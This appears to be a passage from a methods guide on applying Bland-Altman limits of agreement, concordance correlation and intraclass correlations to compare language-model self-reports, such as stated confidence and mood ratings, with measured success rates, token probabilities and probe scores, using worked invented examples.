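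The fitted weights also depend on the range of values each attribute could take, because both studies divided the difference between two options by that range. If a researcher doubles the range of flat sizes and the model's preferences stay the same, the fitted weight for size doubles and the others don't change. The example prompts in both papers show two options and ask for weights without giving the ranges, so the model has to infer what a weight of 60 refers to. It would be clearer to ask how much it matters to move from the smallest flat on offer to the largest.

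A researcher can also avoid the arbitrary scale. Dividing the weight per kilometre from work by the weight per euro of rent gives the extra rent that the model would accept to be one kilometre closer. That scale cancels out, and the model can state the same quantity directly in euros. This fails when the weight for rent is close to zero, because the ratio becomes very unstable. The researcher can instead use the stated weights to predict each choice and count how often the prediction is right.

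### Ratings and probe scores

A probe score is a dot product, s = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + …, where h is the list of activations and v is the probe's direction. The score's size depends on the length the researcher gives v and on how large the activations are, which varies between models and layers, and a score of zero does not necessarily mean a neutral mood.

Martorell and Bianchi therefore standardised the probe scores within each model and reported how many SDs the rating rises for each SD of the score. They could still compare directions of change without a shared unit. Over ten turns, the average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the matching probe scores fell.

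### Why standardising is no remedy

It is tempting to give both measures a common unit by converting them to z-scores, the number of SDs that each reading lies above or below its own average:

z = (x − x̄) / SD(x)

Both sets of z-scores have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, so their mean difference is always zero. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, and the covariance of two sets of z-scores is r. The variance of the differences is therefore 1 + 1 − 2r, and the limits of agreement are

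±1.96 × √[2(1 − r)]

An r of 0.5 gives ±1.96 SD, 0.8 gives ±1.24 and 0.94 gives ±0.68, whatever the data. The same thing happens to the concordance correlation coefficient:

CCC = 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

With z-scores, the CCC becomes 2r / (1 + 1 + 0), which equals r. A paper that reports both r and the CCC for the z-scores therefore reports the same number twice. A Bland-Altman plot of z-scores adds no estimate of bias.

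Standardising can also remove real disagreement when the two measures already share a scale. If every stated confidence is 20 points above the token probability, the two sets of z-scores are identical, so both limits of agreement are 0 and the CCC is 1.

Z-scores are harmless when the aim is to measure association. Plunkett and colleagues standardised their weights so that the regression slope would equal the correlation, and reported it as a correlation. When z-scores are taken over a whole conversation, the two measures can still have different means within the early or late turns. This shows that the measures changed differently over time, but not that either one reads too high.

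### Rescaling to the lowest and highest values

Min-max rescaling sets the lowest reading to 0 and the highest to 100:

x′ = 100 × (x − min) / (max − min)

Rescaling each set to run from 0 to 100 gives a mean difference that looks more informative than one based on z-scores, because it is not zero by construction, but it depends on the lowest and highest values in each set. Suppose five turns have happiness ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and probe scores of 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18. Both sets become 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, which is perfect agreement. If a sixth turn is added with a rating of 8 and a probe score of 26, the first five ratings become 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and the first five probe scores become 0, 12.5, 25, 37.5 and 50. The fifth turn now shows a gap of 30 points, although neither of its original readings has changed.

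The number of items also matters, because larger samples contain more extreme values. For normally distributed readings, the expected range is about 3.1 SD with 10 items, 5.0 with 100 and 6.5 with 1,000. A study of 1,000 turns would therefore report limits of agreement about half as wide as a study of 10 turns with the same two measures. Using the fixed ends of the rating scale, 0 and 9, solves this for the rating, but a probe score has no fixed ends.

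### Bland and Altman's advice on different units

In their 2003 paper, Bland and Altman discuss a comparison of visual grading with scanner measurements in patients with emphysema, a lung disease. They write that one measurement can't simply replace the other because the two don't measure the same quantity. They advise regressing the old method on the new one and computing a 95% prediction interval, the range expected to contain the old method's reading for a new patient. In their simulated data, where the units matched, the interval averaged ±2.85 and the limits of agreement ran from −2.92 to 2.80, so the two approaches can give very similar results.

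Bland (2004), in *How do I compare methods of measurement*, works through an example with 12 people. It predicts the volume of air a person can breathe out in one second (FEV, in litres) from peak expiratory flow (PEF, in litres per minute), which is easier to measure. The fitted line is

FEV = 0.236 + 0.00684 × PEF

and the standard error of a prediction near the middle of the range is 0.704 litres, which gives an interval of about ±1.4 litres. For someone with a peak flow of 600 l/min, the predicted volume is 4.3 litres and the interval runs from 3.0 to 5.7, which would include nine of the 12 people in the sample. Guessing the average for everyone would give about ±2.0 litres, so the peak flow helps, but not much. (Bland notes that the sample is too small for practical use.)

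The same method can predict a probe score from a happiness rating. In a large sample, the prediction interval is about ±1.96 × SD × √(1 − r²), where SD is that of the probe scores. An r of 0.33 narrows the interval by only 6% compared with ignoring the rating, and halving it requires an r of 0.87. Deciding what width is acceptable is harder, because nobody knows what a unit on a probe means for a model in the way doctors know what a litre of lung volume means for a patient. One possible yardstick comes from a check Martorell and Bianchi ran on their probes. They told models to reply in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible, and the median gap in probe score between the two kinds of reply was 2.0 to 6.7 SD, depending on the concept. An interval much narrower than that gap would at least separate the extremes.

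Bratu, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2014), in *Cell Counting in Human Endobronchial Biopsies*, counted immune cells in airway samples from seven smokers and seven non-smokers, per cubic millimetre with a three-dimensional method and per square millimetre with a two-dimensional one. The counts correlated at up to 0.98, but the researchers argued that regression is a form of calibration and does not detect bias. They couldn't subtract one count from the other because the units differed, so they divided the count of one cell type by the count of another within each method, which cancelled the units, and compared these ratios. When they counted every visible cell outline, the two-dimensional method's average ratio was 1.7 times that of the three-dimensional method in non-smokers and 3.4 times in smokers. They concluded that no universal formula could convert between the two methods.

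The objection is correct, but Bland and Altman don't claim that regression makes two methods interchangeable. Bratu and colleagues' result shows instead that a conversion fitted to one group can fail in another. A researcher who fits a conversion for a single model or prompt should therefore test it on other models or prompts before relying on it. The ratio method would miss an error that doubled both cell counts. It also needs a true zero, which importance weights have but mood ratings and probe scores lack.

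### Choosing an analysis

| Self-report and comparison measure | Same unit? | Same quantity? | Suitable analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated chance of success and success rate over repeated attempts | Yes | Yes | Subtract and compute limits of agreement |
| Stated confidence and token probability | Yes | No | Subtract to test whether one can replace the other, but not to test whether the model misstates its confidence |
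| Stated and fitted importance weights | After rescaling by a rule fixed in advance | Yes, if the question makes the ranges clear | Subtract shares or exchange rates, which tests relative importance only |
| Mood rating and probe score | No | Unknown | Report a correlation, or a prediction interval tested on new conversations |

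## Running a Bland-Altman analysis on a self-report

Suppose a researcher asks a model how likely it is to answer each of ten questions correctly, then has it attempt each question several hundred times, so that the measured probabilities have little sampling error. The numbers below are invented, and a real study would need far more than ten questions, but with ten a reader can check every step by hand.

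### Setting the tolerable error

Before looking at any data, the researcher decides how large a difference would be acceptable. Bland and Altman call this a clinical decision, not a statistical one. The acceptable difference depends on how the number will be used.

Suppose a company publishes a model's answers. Having a person check an answer first costs €3, and publishing a wrong answer costs €10. An unchecked answer with probability p of being right has an expected cost of €10 × (1 − p), so checking is cheaper when p is below 70%. If the model's stated confidence is never off by more than Δ, a company that relies on it can choose wrongly only when p is within Δ of 70%, and a wrong choice adds at most €10 × Δ to the expected cost of that answer. A company willing to accept an extra €1 per answer can tolerate an error of 10 percentage points in either direction.

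Medical researchers also choose the tolerance according to how the measurement will be used. *Contactless and continuous monitoring of respiratory rate in a hospital ward* (2024) tested a breathing monitor that doesn't touch the patient. Clinicians typically accept an error of 3 breaths per minute, but the study set the tolerance at 1.2 because a closer match should make it easier to detect changes in a patient's condition.

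The tolerance has to apply to individual differences. Ramírez and colleagues instead applied their 5% criterion to the wristband's average error, which is an easier test to pass.

### Bias and limits of agreement

The researcher subtracts the measured probability from the stated confidence, so a positive difference means the model overstated its chances. The last column gives the average of the two values, which is needed for the plot.

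| Question | Measured probability (%) | Stated confidence (%) | Difference | Mean of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 45 |
| 2 | 30 | 75 | 45 | 52.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 75 | 35 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 30 | 65 |
| 5 | 55 | 80 | 25 | 67.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 85 | 25 | 72.5 |
| 7 | 70 | 85 | 15 | 77.5 |
| 8 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 85 |
| 9 | 90 | 95 | 5 | 92.5 |
| 10 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The differences add up to 240, and their squared distances from their mean add up to 2,490:

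bias = 240 / 10 = 24

SD = √(2,490 / 9) = 16.6

limits of agreement = 24 ± 1.96 × 16.6 = −8.6 and 56.6

On average the model overstates its chances by 24 points, and the upper limit of agreement is far beyond the tolerance of 10. The correlation is 0.99, but the concordance correlation coefficient, which bias lowers, is only about 0.3. If the company checked every answer with a stated confidence below 70%, it would check none of these ten answers, although six have a measured probability below 70%. The expected loss over the ten is €16.50.

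### How certain the estimates are

Ten other questions would have given a different bias and different limits. The standard error of the bias is the SD divided by √n, or 5.3 points here. With ten items, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval is 2.26 instead of 1.96, because the SD is estimated from a small sample. The interval for the bias therefore runs from about 12 to 36 points.

The limits are less certain than the bias. Bland and Altman give their standard error as approximately

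SE(limit) = √(3 × SD² / n)

The standard error of each limit of agreement is about √(3 × SD²/n). The 3 is rounded from 2.92 and combines two sources of error. The mean difference has a variance of SD²/n, and 1.96 times the estimated SD has a variance of about 1.96² × SD²/(2n). In this example the standard error is 9.1, and each limit is uncertain by about 21 points either way. The lower limit could be anywhere from −29 to 12 and the upper limit from 36 to 77.

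According to MedCalc's *Sample size calculation*, part of the manual for a statistics program, a researcher can be confident of agreement only if the tolerance extends beyond the outer ends of both intervals. By that rule the company would need a tolerance of 77 points. Ruling out agreement takes less data. Even the lowest plausible value of the upper limit, 36, is more than three times the company's actual tolerance, so ten questions are enough to reject this self-report as a direct substitute. Bland and Altman reasoned the same way about their 17 pairs of peak-flow readings, where even the most favourable lower limit was −45 l/min.

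These intervals are approximate. The exact interval for a limit is lopsided, because a small sample can easily underestimate an SD by a large factor. *blandaltman* (Chatfield, Cole and colleagues, 2024) describes a command for the statistics program Stata that computes exact intervals. For the ten questions, the exact interval for the upper limit runs from about 43 to 87, so the approximate one is too low at both ends. *The appropriateness of Bland-Altman's approximate confidence intervals for limits of agreement* (Shieh, 2018) also found that approximations perform poorly when they place the limit in the middle of its interval. Since software can compute the exact interval, the approximation is useful mainly for planning.

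### The trend in the plot

A Bland-Altman plot shows each pair's difference against its mean, with horizontal lines at the bias and the two limits of agreement. Here the ten points fall almost on a straight line with a slope of about −0.99, from a difference of 50 at a mean of 45 to a difference of 0 at a mean of 95.

The plain limits assume that the bias and the SD of the differences are constant across the range. In this example the bias varies, so the limits are misleading. They imply that the model could understate its chances on a hard question by 8 points, but it overstated them by 50 on the hardest one. They also include differences that cannot occur. Two percentages with a mean of 95 can differ by at most 10 points, and half the questions have a mean above about 72, where a difference as large as the upper limit of 56.6 is impossible.

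The bias depends on which questions the researcher chose. It is 37 points for the first five and 11 for the last five, so a test with more easy questions would make the same model look better. In the earlier example of two unbiased measures, the limits stayed the same for any choice of questions only because there was no trend.

The company also can't correct the reports by subtracting 24 points from each, which is Bland and Altman's remedy for a consistent bias. The first stated confidence would become 46% against a measured 20%, and the last would become 71% against a measured 95%. The limits of agreement would still be 65 points apart.

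The slope has a simple interpretation when the points lie close to a line. If the stated confidence rises by b points for each point of measured probability, the slope in the plot is

slope = 2(b − 1) / (b + 1)

A slope of −0.985 gives a b of about 0.34, so this model's reports move by only about a third of a point for each one-point change in the measured value. A model that always states the same number produces a slope of −2. Any self-report that stays in a narrow band near the top of the scale will therefore show a steep downward trend, provided the measured values vary.

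*TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing clinical AI models, also interprets a downward trend as a possible sign of proportional bias. Taffé warns in *Effective plots to assess bias and precision in method comparison studies* that unequal noise in the two measures can produce a false trend, so a trend alone doesn't establish proportional bias. In the ten-question example, the correlation of 0.99 leaves little room for noise.

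### Limits that follow the trend

Bland and Altman later published a version of the limits that can change along the scale. The researcher first regresses the differences on the means, which gives

expected difference = 24 − 0.985 × (mean − 71)

where 71 is the average of the ten means. The residuals, the distances of the points from this line, have an SD of 2.15, so the new limits are the line plus and minus about 4.2.

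| Mean of the two values | Plain limits | Regression-based limits |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | −8.6 to 56.6 | 45.4 to 53.8 |
| 71 | −8.6 to 56.6 | 19.8 to 28.2 |
| 95 | −8.6 to 56.6 | −3.9 to 4.6 |

The plain limits of agreement combined a predictable change in bias with a small amount of scatter. Once the fitted line accounts for that change, the distance between the limits falls from 65 points to about 8.

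The scatter may also change along the scale. To allow for this, the researcher regresses the absolute residuals on the means. The average absolute value of a normally distributed residual is its SD multiplied by √(2/π), so multiplying the fitted values from this second regression by √(π/2) gives an estimate of the SD at each point. In the ten-question example the second line is almost flat, so a constant SD will do.

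In *How do I estimate limits of agreement*, Bland works through a case where both the mean difference and the spread change with the size of the measurement, using 88 pairs of blood glucose readings from a finger prick and a laboratory. The finger prick tended to read higher when glucose was low and lower when it was high. The plain limits ran from −2.06 to 2.78 mmol/L and contained 84 of the 88 differences, close to the intended 95%, but the four outside were all at high glucose. With the regression method, the limits were about −0.1 to 1.9 at a glucose of 5 mmol/L and −4.1 to 2.0 at 15. A curve fitted slightly better, but Bland preferred the straight lines because they are easier to use.

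A user who sees only the stated confidence can't calculate the mean of the two values, so these limits need rearranging before anyone can apply them. Solving the equation for the measured probability gives

measured probability ≈ 2.94 × stated confidence − 185

with a margin of about 8 points. A stated 80% then corresponds to a success rate of about 50%. This is a calibration in the measurement-science sense, and it would bring the reports within the company's tolerance of 10 if it held up on new questions.

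The company may not need the conversion. It would lose nothing on these ten questions if it instead checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90%. It would need paired data to find that cut-off, but the high correlation is enough once the cut-off is known.

### The mean or the reference on the horizontal axis

It seems natural to plot the differences against the measured probability, since that is the better measurement. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, argue that this usually creates a trend where none exists. If the reference happens to read too high for some item, the difference (new minus reference) is too low for that item, so high reference readings tend to go with low differences. When the two methods have equal variances and correlate at r, the expected correlation between difference and reference is

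−√[(1 − r) / 2]

They show this with 200 pairs of blood pressure readings, taken at the finger and at the arm. The two methods correlated at 0.83, which gives an expected false correlation of −0.29 between their difference and the arm reading, the reference. The difference actually correlated at −0.14 with the arm reading, +0.44 with the finger reading and +0.17 with the mean of the two. A researcher could have reported a significant downward or upward trend from the same data, depending on which reading they plotted the difference against.

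*Why Bland-Altman plots should use X, not (Y+X)/2* (Krouwer, 2008) recommends plotting the differences against X when X is a reference method. That seems right if the reference has almost no error, because errors in the reference cause the false trend. A success rate from several hundred attempts comes close to meeting this condition, but one from 20 attempts does not. The choice makes little difference in the ten-question example. With a correlation of 0.99 and equal variances, the false correlation would be only about −0.08, while the differences actually correlate at −0.99 with the mean and at almost −1 with the measured probability.

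For most comparisons of self-reports, the mean is the safer default for the horizontal axis. A researcher with a nearly exact reference can also plot the differences against that reference, which makes the horizontal axis easy to interpret.

### Logarithms and log-odds

When the differences between two measures grow in proportion to the size of the readings, taking logarithms of both often makes the spread of the differences constant. Converting the limits of agreement back from logarithms then gives limits for the ratio of one measure to the other. In Bland and Altman's example of two ultrasound views of the heart, one view's reading of how fast the muscle fibres shorten would usually be between 0.80 and 1.27 times the other's. Chatfield and colleagues compared two laboratory methods for measuring a blood protein related to vitamin A. The differences spread out as the protein level rose,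 but the ratios had nearly constant limits of 0.64 and 1.27.

Taking logarithms doesn't remove the trend in the ten questions, because the ratio of stated confidence to measured probability falls from 3.5 on the first question to 1 on the last. Analyse-it's *Estimating regression based limits of agreement when transformation is not enough* explains that a transformation can fail when the differences have opposite signs at low and high values.

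For probabilities, the logit is a more natural choice:

logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]

The logit transformation stretches both ends of the scale equally, so the step from 98% to 99% becomes larger than the step from 50% to 51%. Bland and Altman recommend against every transformation except the logarithm, because the results are hard to convert back into a readable form. The logit is a partial exception, since a difference between two logits converts back into a ratio of odds. On the first question, the stated odds are 7 to 3 and the measured odds are 1 to 4, so the stated odds are 9.3 times the measured odds. On the last question the ratio is 1, so the logit doesn't remove this trend either.

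The logit is also infinite at 0% and 100%, and some models report 100% very often. Replacing 100% with 99% gives a logit of 4.6, while 99.9% gives 6.9, so the limits of agreement can depend heavily on an arbitrary substitution. Regression-based limits in percentage points avoid this problem and are easier to compare with a tolerance.

### Skewed differences

The factor of 1.96 assumes that the differences, though not necessarily the readings themselves, are roughly normally distributed. A histogram of the differences is the obvious check. Bland and Altman recommended one in their first paper and later regretted that few researchers had adopted the practice.

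Self-reports can easily produce skewed differences. Suppose a model always states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time on 90 questions, but only 35% of the time on the other ten. The differences (stated confidence minus accuracy) are 0 for 90 questions and 60 for ten, so the bias is 6, the SD is 18.1 and the limits are −29.5 and 41.5. The model never understates its confidence, yet the lower limit suggests that it could do so by almost 30 points, while all ten serious errors lie above the upper limit.

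The simplest alternative is to sort the differences and report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, here 0 and 60. This requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but with 100 questions each limit depends on only the two or three most extreme differences, and with ten questions the method is useless. Gerke (2020), in *Reporting Standards for a Bland–Altman Agreement Analysis*, calls for research into better methods than simple percentiles.

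Bootstrapping can help show how uncertain such limits are. The researcher draws a new sample of the same size from the existing items, with replacement, recalculates the limits, and repeats this thousands of times. The respiratory-rate study used simulated trials of this kind to choose its sample size because its differences weren't normally distributed.

### Coarse and bounded ratings

Models tend to repeat a few round numbers, which creates patterns in the plot. All the items with the same stated confidence c lie on a single diagonal, because

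difference = 2c − 2 × mean

The two questions with a stated 75% are an example, since the mean rises by 5 and the difference falls by 10 from one to the other. A plot of 1,000 answers may consist almost entirely of parallel stripes with a slope of −2. The stripes show only that the reports are coarse, and the researcher should judge any overall trend from the regression line. Many answers may also fall on the same point, so it helps to draw points larger when they represent more answers.

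The bounds of the scale create another pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, the points must fall within a diamond that is widest at a mean of 50 and narrows to nothing at 0 and 100. The scatter therefore shrinks near the ends, even if the model is no better at judging its chances there.

A researcher might compare happiness ratings from 0 to 9 under two wordings of the question. The ratings share a scale, but subtracting them assumes that the step from 2 to 3 means as much as the step from 7 to 8. Geijer and colleagues note that a mean is not meaningful for ratings that only have an order, and they list the Bland-Altman plot for continuous data only. For two sets of ordered ratings, they suggest methods such as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and can give larger gaps more weight, and the Svensson method, which separates a systematic shift from individual variation. Using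 the expected value over the digits makes the rating continuous but still assumes equal steps.

### How many items to use

Bland (2004), in *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, bases the sample size on how precisely the researcher wants to know the limits. With 12 items, each limit is uncertain by about 1 SD of the differences in either direction. With 100 items this falls to 0.34 SD, and with 200 to 0.24 SD. Bland usually recommends 100. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* (2024) turns the rule into a formula:

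n = 3 × (2 × 1.96 × SD / w)²

where w is the full width of the confidence interval. With an SD of 16.6 points, knowing each limit to within 5 points either way (a w of 10) takes about 128 questions. The SD has to come from a pilot study or earlier work.

Exact intervals need more care in small samples. This table uses factors from Chatfield and colleagues, all in SDs of the differences, measured from the bias:

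| Items | Exact 95% interval for a limit | 95% prediction interval | 95% tolerance interval, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.16 to 3.80 | ±2.37 | ±3.41 |
| 20 | 1.36 to 3.01 | ±2.14 | ±2.76 |
| 50 | 1.55 to 2.53 | ±2.03 | ±2.38 |
| 100 | 1.66 to 2.34 | ±1.99 | ±2.23 |

A prediction interval has a 95% chance of containing the difference for one new item. A tolerance interval is wider because it is designed to contain at least 95% of all future differences in 95% of studies. Francq, Berger and Boachie (2020) argue in *To tolerate or to agree* that the plain limits are too narrow in small samples. With ten items and normally distributed differences, the plain limits (the mean difference ± 1.96 SD) contain only about 91% of new differences on average. Statisticians disagree about which interval researchers should report, but with 100 items the prediction interval is almost identical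 to the plain limits.

Language model researchers can often collect thousands of questions, but getting independent observations is harder. Bland and Altman (2006) warn that treating repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people may make the limits of agreement too narrow. When turns come from the same conversation, one solution is to bootstrap whole conversations instead of single turns.

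Averaging repeated reports also narrows the limits, which then no longer apply to a single report. Bland and Altman met this with their peak-flow meters. When they averaged each person's two readings per meter, the SD of the differences fell from 38.8 to 33.2 l/min. They corrected for it with

SD(corrected) = √(SD(averages)² + s₁²/4 + s₂²/4)

where s₁ and s₂ are the SDs of the differences between repeated readings on each meter. This gave 37.7 l/min, close to the original figure.

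### Common misreadings

Limits of agreement describe how much two measures disagree. Whether that disagreement is acceptable depends on the tolerance. Limits of −8 and 8 points would be acceptable to the company with a tolerance of 10, but not to one with a tolerance of 5. Calling limits "narrow" or "good" therefore means little without a tolerance to compare them with.

The limits are calculated to contain about 95% of the points, however badly the measures agree, so finding that share inside them is not evidence of good agreement. All ten questions in the example lie inside the limits.

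Testing whether the bias differs from zero doesn't show whether two measures agree, because large differences in opposite directions can cancel out. Differences of −40, −20, 20 and 40, for example, have a mean of zero. Zaki and colleagues found that 18% of the studies in their review compared means or used a significance test. They criticise one study for claiming that a bone-tracking method had excellent accuracy because its biases were not significant. It is also a mistake to reject a measure just because its bias is significant. In the 1986 paper, a fingertip oxygen monitor read significantly lower than the existing device, by 0.42 percentage points on average, but Bland and Altman accepted it because the limits of agreement were only −2.0 and 2.8.

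The limits are also easy to confuse with a confidence interval. Adding questions narrows the confidence intervals around the bias and around each limit, but it doesn't shrink the limits towards the bias. With 10,000 questions like the ten in the example, the limits would still be about 65 points apart.

The plot is a check on the assumptions and can't replace the limits of agreement. Bland and Altman complained in 2003 that many researchers treat it as the whole analysis. They describe a study of joint scans that cited their method but plotted the differences against the reference reading, which they had warned researchers not to do. The study reported correlations with p-values but no limits of agreement.

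### What to report

Gerke compared seven published lists of what a Bland-Altman analysis should report. All seven include a check of the assumptions and confidence intervals around the limits of agreement, and six include a tolerance set in advance. Gerke recommends the longest list, which has 13 items. It also covers the structure of the data, the repeatability of each method, any transformation, the bias and limits with their precision, the software, and whether the range of values was wide enough.

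To test the last of these, the researcher pairs the readings at random many times and compares the SD of the differences with the SD from the real pairing. Gerke did this with two sets of measurements of the heart's left atrium in 140 people. The real pairing gave an SD of 1.21 cm², while the smallest SD from 1,000 random pairings was 7.12 cm². For the ten questions, the real pairing gives an SD of 16.6 points and random pairing gives around 26. The stated confidence therefore carries some information about each question, but the SD falls by a much smaller proportion than in Gerke's data.

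One of the seven lists came from a review of 394 articles on self-reported and measured weight and height, probably the closest human parallel to AI self-reports. It left out the items on repeated measurements because studies in that field rarely repeat measurements. Researchers who work with language models have less reason to leave them out, since they can easily ask a model the same question again. They should also report the exact wording of the question, whether they used the number the model wrote or an expected value, and how many replies contained no usable number.

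Setting the tolerance in advance may be the hardest item to follow. When Gerke applied the 13 items to the heart measurements, the limits of agreement were −2.39 and 2.36 cm². Nobody had decided beforehand what limits would be acceptable, so Gerke had to decide after seeing them.

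## Single-number indices of agreement and their parts

A researcher who tests a dozen models, or a dozen wordings of one question, may want a single number to rank them by. *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (Lin, 1989) introduced one such number, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which reaches 1 only when the two readings in every pair are identical.

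### From squared differences to a coefficient

On a scatter plot of stated confidence against measured probability, identical readings lie on the line of equality, which rises at 45 degrees from the origin. A point's squared distance from that line is half the squared difference between its two readings. The average squared difference therefore shows how far the points are from the line, and it expands to

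mean of (x − y)² = var(x) + var(y) − 2·cov(x, y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²

where cov, the covariance, is the average product of the two readings' distances from their own means.

In the ten-question example, the average squared difference between stated confidence (x) and measured probability (y) is 825. That figure is hard to judge alone, so Lin's coefficient compares it with the average to expect from two unrelated sets of readings with the same means and variances. Unrelated readings have a covariance of zero, so the covariance term drops out of the denominator:

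CCC = 1 − mean of (x − y)² / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

= 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²]

The variance is 66 for the stated confidences and 564 for the measured probabilities, the covariance is 190.5, and the bias of 24 points has a square of 576:

CCC = 2 × 190.5 / (66 + 564 + 576) = 381 / 1,206 = 0.32

The denominator has a concrete meaning. If the researcher paired each stated confidence with each of the ten measured probabilities, the 100 squared differences would average 1,206. The real pairing gives 825, which is 32% lower. (These variances use the divisor n. With n − 1, the CCC is 0.33.)

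A CCC from a small sample is very uncertain. Its sampling distribution is also lopsided, so Lin computed confidence intervals after transforming the coefficient to

z = ½ ln[(1 + CCC) / (1 − CCC)]

and tested the approach in a simulation with 5,000 runs. For the ten questions, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

### Shift, spread and scatter

Dividing the top and bottom of the CCC formula by SD(x) × SD(y) turns the numerator into 2r, so the coefficient is r multiplied by a bias-correction factor. VSNi, the company behind the statistics program Genstat, writes the factor as

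C_b = 2 / (v + 1/v + u²)

where v = SD(x) / SD(y) is the scale shift and u = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(SD(x) × SD(y)) is the location shift. The factor equals 1 only if the two sets of readings have the same mean and the same SD. For the ten questions, v is 8.1 / 23.7 = 0.34 and u is 24 / 13.9 = 1.73, which gives a factor of 0.32. With an r of 0.99, the factor accounts for almost all of the shortfall from 1.

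The average squared difference also splits into three parts:

mean of (x − y)² = (x̄ − ȳ)² + (SD(x) − SD(y))² + 2(1 − r) × SD(x) × SD(y)

| Part | Ten questions | Share of total | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the mean | 576 | 69.8% | Subtract 24 points from every report |
| Unequal spread | 244 | 29.6% | Stretch the reports around their average |
| Scatter | 5 | 0.6% | None that works on a single report |
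| Total | 825 | 100% | |

The correlation reflects only the scatter, which makes up less than 1% of the squared error. The scatter looks so small partly because the reports occupy a narrow band. Stretching the reports to the same spread as the measured probabilities increases the scatter from 5 to about 14 squared points, which is still a typical error of less than 4 points.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) also shows a large shift between models that graded the same answers. The grades from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.895, but DeepSeek's were 0.122 lower on average. The differences had an SD of 0.090, so the average squared difference was about 0.023, and roughly two-thirds of it came from the shift. Grades from two DeepSeek models had a lower correlation, 0.820, but their averages were almost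 equal and their average squared difference was only 0.014. The study cites the correlations as evidence that the judges rank answers consistently, which is reasonable, but deciding whether one judge can replace another also requires the average difference and the SD of the differences.

### Objections to the coefficient

Like r, the CCC depends on the range of the items. The five invented answers from earlier, whose token probabilities and stated confidences differed by at most 2 points, have a CCC of 0.15. Adding the sixth answer, far below the rest, raises it to 0.997.

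Parker, Scott and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem with real data in *Using multiple agreement methods for continuous repeated measures data*. They compared a chest band that measures breathing rate with a reference device on 21 patients with chronic lung disease, who sat, walked, swept the floor and climbed stairs. The limits of agreement were −11.6 to 8.4 breaths per minute, well outside the tolerance of ±5. The CCC was 0.68, which they thought might count as acceptable. Breathing rates varied a lot between activities, which raised the CCC without making the two devices' readings any closer. Going by the variances they report, the same errors would give a CCC of only about 0.53 if all the patients had done the same activity.

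The CCC's dependence on the range of values is an advantage when the aim is to find out whether reports distinguish between items. A model that always states 90% has a CCC of 0, even if all the token probabilities are near 90% and the limits of agreement are narrow. Parker and colleagues also note that the CCC can be used when nobody can say what difference would be tolerable, which is common with self-reports. The range matters more when a researcher compares models than when they compare several wordings on the same questions and against the same measured values, because success rates may vary widely across questions for one model and hardly at all for another.

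Another objection is that a single number combines faults that need different remedies. Suppose the measured probabilities have an SD of 20 points. Model A's reports are always 14 points too high. Model B's reports are right on average but change by only half a point for each one-point change in measured probability. Model C's reports have the right average and spread but correlate with the measured values at only 0.8. All three models have a CCC of 0.80. Subtracting 14 points fixes model A's reports, and doubling each report's distance from the average fixes model B's, but no formula applied to individual reports will fix model C's. The typical (root mean square) error also differs, at 14 points for A, 10 for B and about 13 for C.

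It is better to report the CCC together with r, the two means and the two SDs, because a reader can calculate all three parts of the squared error from those five numbers.

### Intraclass correlations

Medical researchers often use a related family of indices, the intraclass correlations (ICCs). In *A Systematic Review of Statistical Methods Used to Test for Reliability*, Zaki, Bulgiba and colleagues (2013) found that 25 of 42 studies of medical instruments used an ICC. Only seven of the 25 reported both the type of ICC and a confidence interval.

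An ICC estimates the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items. The types differ mainly in how they treat a fixed bias, and the choice can change the result completely:

| Type of ICC | Treatment of a fixed bias | Ten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ignores it | 0.60 |
| Absolute agreement | Counts it as disagreement | 0.34 |
| One-way | Counts it as random error | 0.15 |

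For two sets of readings, the consistency form of the ICC is 2·cov(x, y) / [var(x) + var(y)], which is the CCC without the squared bias in the denominator. It still falls when the spreads differ, so it is 0.60 here rather than 0.99. The absolute-agreement form is almost the same as the CCC. The one-way form assumes that the readings of an item are interchangeable, so that neither method tends to give higher readings. It suits repeated runs of one model but not a comparison of stated confidence with another measure.

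Chen and Barnhart (2008), in *Comparison of ICC and CCC for assessing agreement*, showed that ICC estimates are biased when the data break the assumptions of the underlying analysis of variance. The CCC doesn't need those assumptions. For researchers who still prefer an ICC, they recommend a version they call ICC3, because its estimate stays close to the CCC either way. (The label is easy to confuse with ICC(3,1), the usual name for a consistency form.)

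Comparing r with an absolute-agreement ICC quickly indicates how much of the disagreement is systematic. *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026) compared a GPT-5.4 judge with the consensus of human raters on how well people communicated in practice consultations. The correlation was 0.759 and the ICC 0.746, so nearly all the disagreement was scatter. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three people rated how positive or negative 80 sentences were. Their ratings correlated at 0.940 to 0.972, and the ICC for a single rater was 0.953.

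An ICC can describe either one rater or the average of several. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) reports values of 0.48 to 0.67 for the average score of three judge models. The formula

ICC(one judge) = ICC(average of k) / [k − (k − 1) × ICC(average of k)]

converts these to about 0.24 to 0.40 for a single judge. A user who sees one self-report needs the single-reading figure.

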